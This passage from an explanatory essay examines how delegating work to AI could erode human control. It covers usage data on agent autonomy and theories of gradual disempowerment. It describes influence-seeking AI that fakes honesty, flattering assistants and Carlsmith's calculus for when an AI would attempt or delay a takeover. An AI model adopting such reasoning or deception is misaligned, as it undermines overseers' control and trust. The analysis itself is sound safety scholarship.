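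Anthropic's testers had some experience, but they were protecting a project that wasn't theirs. A developer whose own customer database was at risk would probably refuse more than the testers' 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands. The evidence from real projects is less dramatic. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged for review, 6.3 per cent of the manually approved ones contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have done different kinds of work.

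### Beginners approve, regulars interrupt

People check an agent differently as they get used to it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions using a tool that summarises usage without exposing individual conversations. People who had used Claude Code fewer than fifty times let it run with full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while those who had used it 750 times did so in over 40 per cent.

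Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns, compared with 5 per cent for users with about ten sessions. A turn is one stretch of work, from when Claude starts until it stops. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action beforehand to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

That reading is plausible, and it makes the rise in automatic approval less alarming. But stepping in works only if somebody is watching and the damage is slow enough to stop. Summer Yue was watching when OpenClaw began deleting her email, and she still had to run to her computer to stop it. Frequent users may also have been more trusting from the start, since someone who disliked letting an agent work unsupervised would be unlikely to reach 750 sessions.

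The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest turns got longer. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeded rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. It rose smoothly, without jumping when new models came out, which suggests that users were letting the models use more of the abilities they already had.

Claude Code is mostly for programmers, so the researchers also looked at Anthropic's API, through which other companies build Claude into their own software. They had Claude classify a random sample of 998,481 tool calls, each a single use of a tool such as a search or a database. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73 per cent. Only 0.8 per cent appeared to be irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer, but that is still about 8,000 actions in the sample.

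People were involved in 87 per cent of the calls on the simplest tasks, like editing a line of code, but in only 67 per cent on the most complex, so they were not saving their attention for the difficult work. Anthropic says this is partly because approving each step becomes impractical when there are hundreds. The researchers couldn't see everything that happened outside the API, so some of these actions may have been tests, and a person may have reviewed others later.

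### Handing over the whole task

Anthropic's Economic Index, which it began publishing in February 2025, measures delegated tasks. It sorts conversations into automation, where the user has Claude do a task outright, and augmentation, where the user and Claude work on it together. In the first edition, augmentation accounted for 57 per cent and automation for 43 per cent, according to Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025).

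The move towards automation has not been steady. Automation had overtaken augmentation in the edition Anthropic published in September 2025, but it then fell back. In data from November 2025, Anthropic classed 52 per cent of chats as augmentation and 45 per cent as automation. PPC Land puts augmentation at 53 per cent in February 2026.

In the March 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) also found that chat users who had signed up at least six months earlier were more likely than other users to work through several versions with Claude and less likely to hand it the whole job. This seems to contradict the findings on Claude Code, where regular users approved more actions automatically.

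The most likely explanation is that people choose a product according to how much they want to delegate, and the product then encourages them. Coding was moving from chat to agents during these months, which would leave the more collaborative work in chat. For the June edition, Anthropic (2026) compared the same kinds of work across products. The median blog post took 13 rounds of exchange in chat or Cowork, while the median Claude Code session that produced one contained a single human prompt.

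A classifier also scored how much Claude decided for itself, on a scale from 1 to 5. Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher on average, and 0.26 points higher among sessions that used Sonnet, one of Anthropic's mid-range models. So the product seems to affect Claude's autonomy a good deal, separately from the model's ability. Even so, someone who has Claude write an entire blog post and reads it before publishing has delegated only the writing.

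### Advice that people follow to the letter

A person can let an AI run part of her life without giving it permission to do anything. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of this in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on each of three risks: that the user might come away with false beliefs, leave moral judgments to the AI, or hand over decisions that ought to reflect her own values.

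The researchers call these risks disempowerment potential because they can seldom tell from a transcript what the person did afterwards. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, which would be 76,000 a day for a chatbot with a hundred million daily conversations.

Moderate or severe cases made up about 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1 per cent of those on software. In one pattern, users had Claude write their romantic messages over fifty or a hundred exchanges, with emojis and instructions on how many hours to wait before sending. They copied the text almost word for word and came back for the next line. Some people who sent messages Claude had drafted later regretted it and felt the words weren't theirs.

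Among the conversations users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential got a thumbs-up more often than average. Developers who train their models on short-term approval could therefore be training them to encourage deference. People may also like to defer and have good reasons to, as patients often do with doctors.

The exact rates are uncertain. When Sharma and colleagues compared the ratings with human judgments, more than 95 per cent were within one level, but this is a loose test on a scale with only four levels. They also found that the problem grew between late 2024 and late 2025, but that finding is based on conversations on which users had sent feedback, and the kind of person who sends feedback may have changed over that period.

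Claude only answered in text here, at position 2 on the scale of access. The user delegated the drafting but kept all the formal authority, since she pressed "send" herself. If she sends whatever the AI writes, though, her authority makes little difference to what happens. The same was true of the furniture importer's manager, who hardly ever changed her assistant's drafts.

### Who writes the code

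The most widely quoted figures on delegation are for programming. Before Anthropic launched Claude Code in February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code added to the company's shared codebase. By May 2026 it wrote more than 80 per cent, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75 per cent of the company's new code, up from 50 per cent the previous autumn. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) notes that engineers had to approve this code.

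Executives and enthusiasts have sometimes overstated how much work AI does. In 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that his prediction of AI writing 90 per cent of code had come true within the company, then added that this applied to many teams but not uniformly. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* put the company-wide average nearer 50 per cent. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, said that AI wrote all of his own code, while a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company-wide figure was between 70 and 90 per cent.

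Other programmers delegated less. A study in *Science*, cited by Fortune, estimated that AI wrote about 29 per cent of the Python functions that people in the United States published on GitHub, a site for sharing code. In a survey by the software company Sonar, 1,149 technology professionals estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42 per cent of their code in 2025. "Significantly assisted" is a broad category, so the two figures aren't really comparable.

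All of these figures measure delegated tasks. HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* describes engineers at Anthropic as now directing and reviewing code where they used to type it. But in the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. An engineer who spent the same number of hours on it as before could spend only an eighth as long on each line. Reviews can therefore become cursory even if the share of AI-written code and the rule that a person must approve it stay the same.

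By October 2026 Pichai had lost interest in the percentage of code written by AI. *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz* (Fraga, 2026) reports that Google now tracks productivity and quality instead. That makes sense for a business, but a better measure of how much authority programmers had given up would be the share of code that nobody read before it ran.

### A city council, a minister and a benefits office

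Public institutions also delegate work to AI systems. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, unanimously passed an ordinance written by ChatGPT. A councillor, Ramiro Rosário, had asked the chatbot for a law to stop the city from charging residents when their water meters were stolen. He submitted the draft unchanged and didn't tell his 35 colleagues where it came from until after the ordinance had taken effect.

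The council unknowingly delegated the drafting but kept its authority over the text, since any member could have amended it or voted against it. The US Department of Transportation later planned to delegate drafting openly and on a larger scale. In January 2026 the news organisation ProPublica reported that officials there wanted to draft federal regulations with Google's Gemini, and hoped to go from an idea to a draft ready for review in thirty days. Officials would still have to approve each rule, but how carefully they could check it would depend on how many drafts they received and how long they had to read each one.

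Albania went further, at least in name, when its prime minister, Edi Rama, appointed an AI system called Diella as minister for public procurement in September 2025. He said that it would make government tenders free of corruption. Diella had started out as an assistant on the state's website for public services. The presidential decree, however, made Rama legally responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. If Diella came to choose the winners of tenders, whoever wrote its instructions and selected its data would also have a good deal of power.

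Michigan had already given more authority than that to a program far simpler than a language model. From October 2013, the state's unemployment agency let MiDAS, which followed fixed rules, decide whether people had claimed benefits fraudulently, in thousands of cases without any employee examining the file. The state then demanded the money back with heavy penalties, and took it out of people's wages and tax refunds. Officials later reviewed 22,427 of the decisions MiDAS had made alone and found that 93 per cent were wrong. The agency could legally overrule MiDAS throughout, but took almost two years to bring people back into the decisions.

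## How many small delegations could add up to a loss of human control

Michigan was able to correct MiDAS because people outside the agency could still check its decisions. Claimants found lawyers, and judges heard their cases. If the state had delegated the lawyers' and judges' work to software too, the mistakes would have been much harder to notice and fix. Writers worried about this kind of general dependence long before computers existed, but they mostly described the outcome. Since 2019, AI researchers have tried to work out the steps that could lead to it.

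### Early warnings about dependence

In June 1863 a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, published *Darwin among the Machines*, a letter by the English writer Samuel Butler. Butler wrote that machines were evolving far faster than animals or plants, with people doing the breeding. He expected people to spend more and more of their lives tending machines, until it was plain that people were the servants. He didn't expect the machines to attack anyone. He called for every machine to be destroyed immediately, and added that if this was already impossible, people's servitude had begun.

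The letter was at least partly a joke, but Butler returned to the idea in *Erewhon* (1872), a novel about a country that has destroyed its more recent machines. A scholar there argues that machines "serve that they may rule", and that people would die out within six weeks if they lost all their tools and mechanical knowledge.

The mathematician Norbert Wiener argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that if a machine acts much faster than people think, their criticism of what it does may come too late to matter. He concluded that they should make sure, before they start it, that its purpose is the one they really want.

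Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, drew wide attention to a passage about dependence on machines when he quoted it in *Wired* in April 2000. The passage suggested that people would accept more and more of the machines' decisions because those decisions worked better than their own. Machines would gain power this way, without a revolt and without people handing it over on purpose. Eventually society would become too complicated for people to run, and switching the machines off would amount to suicide.

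The passage was by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who killed three people and injured 23 with bombs between 1978 and 1995. Joy condemned the crimes but thought the reasoning deserved an answer. Kaczynski also considered what would happen if people kept control of the machines. He expected a small elite to hold that control and no longer need everyone else's work. Some of today's critics think this second outcome is more likely.

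### Getting what can be measured

Paul Christiano, one of the people who suggested the WebGPT project, described two ways that humans might lose control in *What failure looks like* (2019). He expected them to happen together, but they have different causes.

Christiano's first argument starts from the fact that machine learning works best on goals that people can measure quickly. If a campaign wants Bob to vote for Alice, a program can try thousands of messages and keep whatever works. It can't use trial and error to find out whether voting for Alice would help create the society Bob wants, because nobody can measure that quickly. Christiano lists similar pairs, such as raising someone's reported satisfaction versus helping them live well, or reducing reported crime versus preventing crime.

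Reported burglaries can fall even when actual burglaries do not. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a city has 1,000 burglaries a year and victims report 60 per cent of them. If better patrols prevent 100 burglaries, reports fall from 600 to 540. If the police instead make reporting so tedious that only 40 per cent of victims bother, reports fall to 400 while burglaries stay at 1,000. A system trained to reduce reports will favour making reporting tedious over improving patrols.

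People already know this trick, and Christiano expects them to catch it for a while and improve the measures. But each correction is harder than the last. Once the system is too complex for people to reason about, they have to find corrections by trial and error too, which again means choosing something easy to measure. In his scenario, companies then profit by manipulating customers, and when investors try to use their wealth to change the world, their advisers persuade them that they are succeeding. People may never all agree that something has gone wrong, partly because they really do get richer for some time. A country that pauses to reconsider also falls behind the others.

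Tobias Baumann, a researcher on long-term risks, objected that organisations have always chased easy targets, and that a more advanced AI might be better at pursuing difficult ones. Christiano replied that he was describing the most likely failure of current methods, not a necessary feature of AI. Those methods, he said, mostly try many things and do more of what works. Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, expected people to use AI to improve their own reasoning as well, which would help them keep up.

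It isn't yet clear which effect is stronger. Claude's users gave thumbs-up ratings to conversations that risked weakening their own judgment, which is a small example of Christiano's gap. But Sharma and colleagues used AI models to find that pattern, the kind of help Shah had in mind.

### Systems that seek influence

The second half of *What failure looks like* describes a scenario in which some AI systems want influence for themselves. A system that wanted influence and understood its situation would do well in training, because it would need a good score to be put to use. People therefore couldn't use the score to tell it apart from a system that does what they intended.

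Christiano didn't know how often training would produce such systems. Many goals would give a system some reason to seek influence, and only one goal is the intended one. But training changes a system gradually, so it might learn to do roughly the right thing before it was sophisticated enough to fake doing so. He thought influence-seeking was very plausible unless people made a special effort to prevent it.

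It would also be hard to remove. If people give more responsibility to systems that seem honest, then seeming honest becomes the best way to gain responsibility. People can catch a system that is only pretending to be honest as long as they understand more than it does. Once they don't, they need other AI systems to catch it, and those systems come from the same sort of training.

Christiano describes a loud ending and a quiet one. In the loud ending, society has automated so much that it couldn't recover if many systems failed at once. A war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack makes a few systems fail, the disruption spreads, and influence-seeking systems then have more to gain by grabbing what they can than by behaving well. Fixing small failures promptly might make this worse, because people would never see a medium-sized failure that could warn them. In the quiet ending, generals give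 an order one day and nothing happens. When they try to respond, they have to rely on the same automated systems.

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, pointed out a weakness in the loud ending. The systems with the most influence would also lose the most in a catastrophe, so they would have good reason to prevent one. The world's leaders could all launch coups on the same day, but people don't worry about that. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who often writes about AI risk, replied with the example of China's warlord era, when many military commanders became independent rulers with little coordination. In his view, today's leaders don't do this because most of them would gain nothing by it. The danger therefore depends on whether AI systems would expect to be better off after a catastrophe, which nobody can know without knowing their goals.

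On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano described a later stage in which people have delegated their work to something like 100 billion AI employees. By then they would have no other workforce to turn to, and the AIs could stop anyone who tried to dismiss them.

### A web of automated companies

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, wrote *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) to show that humans could lose control without any particular system being the cause. In its main story, software companies sell a tool that advises managers. The managers find that the tool can run their staff directly, and companies that don't adopt it fall behind. The most automated firms in mining, construction and energy start trading mainly with each other because they can close deals faster that way. One of them automates engineering too. Within a few years, most of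 these firms have replaced all their workers, who receive generous retirement packages.

Goods become abundant and cheap, so it is hard to argue in court that the companies are hurting anyone. Even their own boards can't tell whether the companies still serve people or merely keep them content. By the time people are sure something is wrong, the factories are well defended and supply everyone's basic needs. The companies keep expanding and gradually use up resources that people need but machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

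Critch then tells variations of the story. In one, the engineers automate their jobs before the managers do. In another, the banks and regulators try to keep up, but some countries relax their rules to attract the companies, and stricter countries have to follow or lose importance. The outcome is the same each time, because competition pushes everyone involved in the same direction. Critch compares this to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the rest keep going and the stray soon rejoins them, and it hardly matters who is in front. Critch recommends both building AI systems that care about human survival and reducing the competitive pressure, and he thinks the second has received too little technical attention.

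Christiano didn't think the story worked if the AI systems really served their owners, because the shareholders would then receive the companies' wealth and would presumably spend some of it on staying alive. A system that takes someone's property and won't give it back when asked is a clear case of misalignment, which means an AI system failing to do what its owners want.

Critch answered that alignment is a matter of degree. An AI chief executive might at first meet the board often to check that its decisions match what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells it to decide more on its own, while wishing that other boards would stop doing the same. Small departures from what the board wants can then accumulate. If each decision kept 99.99 per cent of what the board cared about, and the losses multiplied, almost nothing would be left after a million decisions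 (0.9999 to the millionth power is about 4 in 10⁴⁴). This assumption is extreme, because real errors partly cancel out and the board could correct some of them by meeting even once a year, but the risk that losses compound is a reason to keep holding the meetings.

### How fast would cautious owners fall behind?

Christiano also doubted that competition was strong enough to do the damage, and a simple model of investment makes the disagreement clearer. Suppose that everyone earns the same return r on their capital and reinvests part of it. An owner who reinvests a fraction s sees her capital grow at the rate s × r. If the average fraction is S, the whole economy grows at S × r. By the time the economy is G times its original size, her share of it has been multiplied by

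G^(s/S − 1).

If one owner reinvests 95 per cent and spends the rest on human purposes, while other owners reinvest 99 per cent, then after the economy has grown 10,000-fold she is thousands of times richer and still has 69 per cent of her original share. Christiano's rough estimate of the remaining share was about half. On these assumptions, people can afford to look after themselves almost indefinitely without being squeezed out.

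The result depends heavily on the assumption of equal returns. Suppose she reinvests as much as everyone else but earns a return 20 per cent lower, because she insists on understanding her companies' larger decisions. Her share is multiplied by G^(−0.2), which leaves her with about 16 per cent of her original share. An owner who consumed half her income would keep about 1 per cent. Feeding and housing people is cheap in a rich economy, but checking the AI's work may not be, because waiting for a person costs more as the AI gets faster.

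Even 16 per cent of a vast economy is a great fortune, but she keeps it only if the law continues to protect her property. Critch was more worried than Christiano about what would happen before then. In 2021 he estimated a chance of at least 10 per cent that competing societies would gradually give up control of their technology this century until humanity died out. He put the chance of a takeover by a single system at about 3 per cent at most. These were personal estimates, and he said that both had fallen over the previous three years.

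### Selection and accumulation

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the research non-profit Center for AI Safety, treated the same pressure as a kind of evolution in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Natural selection requires only that individuals differ, that they pass on their characteristics, and that some characteristics help them spread. AI systems meet all three conditions because developers make many versions, base new ones on old ones, and copy the versions that bring in customers. If companies and armies that give their AI more freedom do better than those that don't, the systems with more freedom will spread regardless of what anyone intended.

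The market share of a favoured kind of agent grows by the same arithmetic as the frequency of a favoured gene. Suppose that agents that never wait for approval start with 1 per cent of the market, and that the ratio of their use to that of agents that wait rises by 10 per cent each quarter. They reach half the market after about 48 quarters, or twelve years. If the ratio rises by 50 per cent each quarter, they reach it in less than three years.

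Hendrycks expects selection to favour selfish systems, meaning ones that promote their own spread at the expense of others, including by deceiving people or gathering power. This step is less certain than the first, because selection can also favour friendliness, as it has over thousands of years of dog breeding. What spreads depends on who chooses and what they can see. Honesty would be an advantage if customers could recognise it, but customers who saw only the end result would reward agents that were good at making work look complete. Hendrycks suggests changing the conditions by giving AI systems better motives, limiting what they can do, and building institutions that reward cooperation.

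In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh named this kind of risk "accumulative" and distinguished it from "decisive" risk, in which a very capable AI causes a sudden catastrophe. In the accumulative kind, many smaller harms build up and interact. For example, manipulation makes people trust each other less, insecure systems leave infrastructure exposed, and job losses strain governments. None of these alone would destroy a healthy society, but together they weaken it until it collapses under a shock it would once have survived, such as a large cyberattack.

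Her distinction is about how the damage happens and doesn't settle who ends up with power. A society can collapse in this way without any AI system gaining control of anything. A takeover requires institutions to keep working after people have stopped directing them, and Jan Kulveit and his co-authors examined that case in 2025.

### Why institutions have served people

Kulveit and colleagues begin by asking why economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do. One reason is that people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy. The other is that none of these systems could run without human work and thought, which is easy to miss because it has always been true. A company has to pay people enough to come in, and a government can do nothing if its officials and soldiers refuse to act. Even a bad ruler needs people healthy enough to work.

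AI could remove this second protection a little at a time. Companies replace workers when an AI does the job more cheaply or faster. Earlier machines replaced workers too, but those workers could move to jobs that machines couldn't do. If AI can do nearly all mental work and robots can do the rest, there may be no such jobs left. People would then lose their wages and the power to resist work they object to by striking, quitting or quietly doing it badly.

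*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a detailed critique, finds this step unconvincing as it stands. People who lose their wages can still own the companies, land and computers. If AI systems aren't paid, all the income goes to human owners. If they are paid, competition between easily copied workers might drive their wages down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax anything above that. That seems right, but most people own very little capital. One of Kulveit's co-authors replied that shareholders already have little idea what their companies do, and expected legal rights for AI systems to be the first real change in ownership.

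Culture depends on people in a less obvious way. Ideas and customs spread from person to person, so one that ruined or killed the people who held it tended to disappear with them. AI systems can now write, recommend and discuss ideas, and keep people company, so an ideology could spread among them and through them even if it did human communities no good. The critique accepts that this check on harmful ideas would weaken, and counts it among the paper's best points. It adds that people would still choose what to read and watch, and that those who chose badly would visibly do worse, giving others a reason to copy those who chose well.

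States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Historically a large population made a country strong, but *Superintelligence Strategy* expects national power to depend increasingly on how many AI chips a country has and how capable its AI systems are. Kulveit and colleagues imagine politicians asking AI which laws to pass, how to word them and eventually what existing laws mean. Human judgment might come to look like a source of delay, or even a security risk.

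### A state that lives on AI profits

Taxes show most clearly how a state's incentives could change. Suppose a country produces 100 a year, of which 60 goes to workers as wages and 40 to companies as profits, and the government taxes both at 30 per cent. It collects 30, 18 of it from wages. Now suppose a school programme costs 1 a year and raises wages by a twelfth, or 5. The government gets back 1.5 in extra tax. Even a finance minister who cared only about revenue would pay for the schools.

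After AI has taken over most of the work, the country produces 500, of which 5 goes to wages and 495 to profits. At the same tax rates, the government collects 150, five times as much as before, but only 1.5 of it comes from wages. The same school programme still costs 1 and raises wages by a twelfth, but that is now only about 0.4, which brings in 0.125 in extra tax. The minister would raise more revenue by building a power line to a data centre.

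| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | 60 | 5 |
| Profits | 40 | 495 |
| Tax revenue | 30 | 150 |
| Share of revenue from wages | 60% | 1% |
| Extra tax from a school programme costing 1 | 1.5 | 0.125 |

The effect of a general strike would change in the same way. At first, a strike would stop nearly all production and cost the government most of its income, but a later one would cost it 1 per cent of its income.

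Nothing in the example makes the government treat people badly. It could use about a quarter of its revenue to replace all the take-home pay that workers lost. It has become much more able to look after its citizens, but it has lost a selfish reason to do so. What happens next depends on whether citizens can still make the government look after them.

Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which live on income from oil or other resources rather than on taxing their people. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine developed the same comparison in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays arguing that powerful people would stop investing in everyone else once AI did the work. The historical evidence that resource wealth weakens democracy is mixed. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth tended to go with less democracy. But a 2011 study by Stephen Haber and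 Victor Menaldo, which followed individual countries over many decades, found no general tendency for oil to make them less democratic. Norway was a stable democracy when it struck oil in 1969 and remains one.

Norway suggests that institutions can survive the loss of the tax link if they are strong beforehand. But it is only a partial test, because the Norwegian state still needs Norwegians to staff its hospitals, ministries and army. A state with automated police would not depend on anyone's willingness to enforce its orders. Oil-rich autocracies are also an imperfect guide to a loss of human control, because people still run them, even if those rulers neglect their subjects.

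### How one loss weakens the other defences

People who lose influence in one part of society usually defend themselves through another. If companies treat workers badly, they can vote for a stricter labour law, and if a government becomes oppressive, newspapers and churches can organise people against it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this works less well when people are losing influence everywhere at once. Companies that profit from replacing workers with AI can use the money to lobby politicians and to pay for media that present the change as progress. Laws and attitudes then shift in the companies' favour, and the companies replace more workers.

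Problems in one part of society also spread to others. When wages disappear, people need the state to support them in place of the job market. This makes them more dependent on the state at a time when it has less need of their goodwill.

Whether such a spiral runs away depends on how strongly each loss of influence causes others. Suppose that every loss leads to further losses elsewhere that are k times as large. An initial loss of 1 grows to 1 + k + k² + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − k) if k is less than 1. The total is 2 when k is 0.5 and 10 when k is 0.9. If k is 1 or more, the losses continue until people have no influence left. Kulveit and his co-authors make a good case that k is above zero, but they don't estimate it, and their argument depends on roughly how large it is.

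At the end of the process, people might be unable to secure even food and shelter, because companies and governments would have more profitable uses for the land and energy. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Position*, a version for a leading machine-learning conference, that humanity faces existential risk from gradual disempowerment. Matthew Barnett replied that losing influence gradually need not be a disaster, comparing it to the decline of the aristocracy during the industrial revolution, which few people now regret.

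### Which versions need an AI that wants power

Only some of these arguments assume that an AI system wants power.

| Argument | Must an AI want power? | What drives the loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, measurable goals | No | Trial and error on goals that only stand in for what people want |
| Christiano, influence-seekers | Yes | Systems gain trust by seeming helpful |
| Critch | No | Competition between companies |
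| Hendrycks | Not at first, but selection may produce it | More copies of whatever spreads best |
| Kasirzadeh, accumulative risk | No | Many harms, then a shock |
| Kulveit and colleagues | No | Institutions that no longer need people |

The economist Tyler Cowen called the argument of Kulveit and his co-authors one of the smarter ones he had seen, but he wasn't convinced. He thought that AI systems in different countries were unlikely to band together against people, and that checks and balances would continue. This doesn't refute the argument, which doesn't require AI systems to cooperate with each other any more than companies do today. He also asked when humans had ever been in control, which is a better question because no person or committee has ever steered civilisation. Kulveit and his co-authors would have to answer that people didn't need to steer it as long as everything that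 happened needed their participation.

A loss of control that involves no power-seeking may still require AI systems that are somewhat misaligned. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that badly misaligned systems will probably seek power, so the familiar fear of AI seizing power applies, while well-aligned systems will work for their owners, who will keep their power. On this argument, gradual disempowerment of everyone is most plausible with systems between these extremes, which would never revolt but would flatter their users, hide bad news and follow only the letter of their instructions.

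According to the critique, this middle state is unlikely to last, because developers would have millions of fast, capable AI systems working on alignment for years. Those systems would either make their successors better aligned, which would shrink the problem, or sabotage the work, which would count as taking power rather than being given it. Another possibility is that the technical work succeeds but people then don't ask for honest systems. The critique mentions this only briefly, but it may be the most realistic route to a loss of control, because it requires no technical failure.

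### The objection from loyal advisers

Carl Shulman, the former AI-box gatekeeper, objected to Critch's stories in 2021. He argued that if AI systems become as capable as these arguments assume, they should also be excellent at foreseeing trouble. Someone with a truthful AI adviser could ask where current trends were leading, and would act if warned that they were about to lose everything. Governments regulate companies and invade countries for reasons much less serious than their own destruction. A handful of them control most of the world's economy and military power, so few people would need to agree. Shulman compared the problem to avoiding nuclear war, which rival powers have managed so far, rather than to climate change, where the harm is slower and falls partly on others.

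*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes the objection in more detail. The leaders of the United States, China and the main AI companies might number a few dozen people. They would want truthful advice and could get it. They would deal with each other repeatedly, so agreements would be easier to sustain than in a single round of the payoff table that two AI companies faced. At worst, they could stay in a bunker while their AI delegates competed furiously outside, then come out and take charge of whatever the delegates had won. Because the change would be gradual, people could study it as it happened, with much better tools than they have now.

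The critique concludes that if alignment is solved, the disempowerment of all humans is perhaps ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power among a few people or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, also doubts that gradual delegation would end in a loss of human control if developers could cheaply align each system with its user. He worries more about people using AI to grab power.

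This argument is strong for presidents and chief executives but much weaker for everyone else. A bookkeeper's loyal adviser might explain clearly that her job, her vote and her savings will soon count for very little, but she would have about as much power to prevent it as she has now. The few people who could prevent it might not mind, since they would gain from it. This is Kaczynski's second possibility, which would be a disaster for most people but not an AI takeover.

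### The reply from competition and coordination

David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, replied that even perfectly loyal advisers might not be able to solve problems that nobody can solve alone. Both sides in an arms race may know that it is a bad idea and still arm because neither can trust the other. Better advisers might help them find a treaty and check that both keep it. The advisers might also invent new kinds of threats and commitments, or warn the weaker side that a complicated agreement would leave it helpless later. Duvenaud said he wasn't certain whether such problems get easier or harder when everybody becomes smarter at the same time.

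He offered an analogy in which monkeys live in a valuable forest beside a human city. Some of the monkeys have human representatives who sincerely work for them. But the representatives have to spend part of their effort on their clients, while most people in the city are busy with their own affairs, so the representatives slowly fall behind. Developers and the government keep bidding for the forest. Although the representatives never betray anyone, in the end even the monkeys with investments have to sell, and then the rent ruins them.

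In the investment model, the monkeys can keep most of their share for a very long time if representing them reduces an adviser's growth by 4 per cent, but not if it reduces it by 20 per cent. The story also assumes that the city's laws let outsiders price the monkeys out, which human owners with armies and parliaments might refuse to allow. The analogy therefore shows that loyal representation isn't sufficient, but it doesn't establish that people would be as badly placed as the monkeys.

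Another reply is that people often don't want the advice. An adviser that respects its owner's wishes won't raise subjects the owner doesn't want to hear about. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* criticises the theory, but then builds its own best version of it on this point and finds the result more convincing than expected. In this version, about twenty leading AI companies compete for customers, and hundreds of smaller companies adapt the leading companies' models. Customers like assistants that flatter them and play down distant risks, so companies sell those. People who profit from handing over control adopt beliefs that make it seem right, such as the belief that an AI's own projects are as worthwhile as anyone's. Some customers still buy truthful assistants, but others deny that these are any more truthful and take their warnings as an insult.

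In this version, sensible people keep their savings and their honest advisers but become a shrinking minority because they start fewer AI companies and delegate less. Every step resembles something people already do with news, diets or pensions. Losing control would still require nearly everyone with real power to keep delegating for years, including heads of government whose positions are at stake.

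Recent experience with AI companies partly supports each side. Anthropic's leaders had excellent information about the risks and still gave up the company's promise to pause unilaterally, so a lack of warnings was not the problem there. But they did withhold Mythos Preview from the public. Loyal advisers would help most if they could make a slow loss of influence look as concrete as a list of software flaws.

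## Whether being given power is easier for an AI than taking it

Writers who worry about delegation tend to treat it as the easiest route to an AI takeover. "Easiest" can mean that an AI needs less capability to be given power than to take it, that it meets less resistance, or that it can end up in power without intending to. These are separate claims. Michigan gave authority to MiDAS, which was far too simple to intend anything, but generals might fiercely resist handing an army to a system capable of running it.

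Accounts in which people lose control without any AI seeking power depend on the claim about intention. The claims about capability and resistance matter most for an AI that does want power, because it can choose between trying to take power now and doing its work while people keep giving it more.

### What would make an AI try

In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks what would have to be true of an AI before a takeover attempt made sense to it. First, the AI must be able to make and carry out plans, and it must consider takeover as one of them. It must also care about some outcome in the world, over a period long enough to win power and then use it. If its only goal is to bring somebody coffee within five minutes, a takeover that takes a month would not help.

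Carlsmith expects developers to build most of these features on purpose, because customers want assistants that can run a company or carry out an experiment. He is less sure that AI systems will have very long-term goals.

An AI with all these features would still attempt a takeover only if it preferred that to its best alternative. Carlsmith names five factors in that choice: how good the alternative is, how much the AI would value the world after a successful takeover, how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get there (such as lying or killing), how likely it is to succeed, and how bad failure would be. In a later essay, Carlsmith compares the AI to an employee who could try to steal $10 million from her company, with a 50% chance of getting away with it. If she succeeds, she will have to live abroad under a false name. Her decision depends on how much she likes her job, wants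 the money, minds stealing and fears getting caught.

A formula captures the trade-off. Let W be the value the AI puts on success, after subtracting whatever it dislikes about getting there. Let F be the value of failure, B the value of the best alternative and p the chance of success. The AI should try only if pW + (1 − p)F is greater than B, which means that p must exceed

(B − F)/(W − F).

If W is 100, F is 0 and B is 20, the AI needs a better than 20 per cent chance of success for an attempt to be worthwhile. If failure is bad enough for the AI that F is −100, it needs a better than 60 per cent chance.

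Carlsmith's main point is that older arguments about AI risk assume a takeover would be very easy. If success is almost certain, the AI can ignore what it would lose by failing, and if it has many ways to win, it can avoid any that it objects to. Even a slight preference for being in charge is then enough reason to take over. In Nick Bostrom's example, an AI that wants to make at least one paperclip takes over the world so that it can keep checking that it has made one. This makes sense only if the AI has practically nothing to lose by trying, because with a serious chance of failure it would be risking its paperclip for very little gain.

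### Waiting for a better chance

An AI with a poor chance today may have a much better one after people have given it more access and authority. Let p(now) be its chance of succeeding if it tries to seize power today, p(later) its chance at some later date, and r the chance that its goals and its position survive until then. If nothing else matters, waiting is better when

r × p(later) > p(now).

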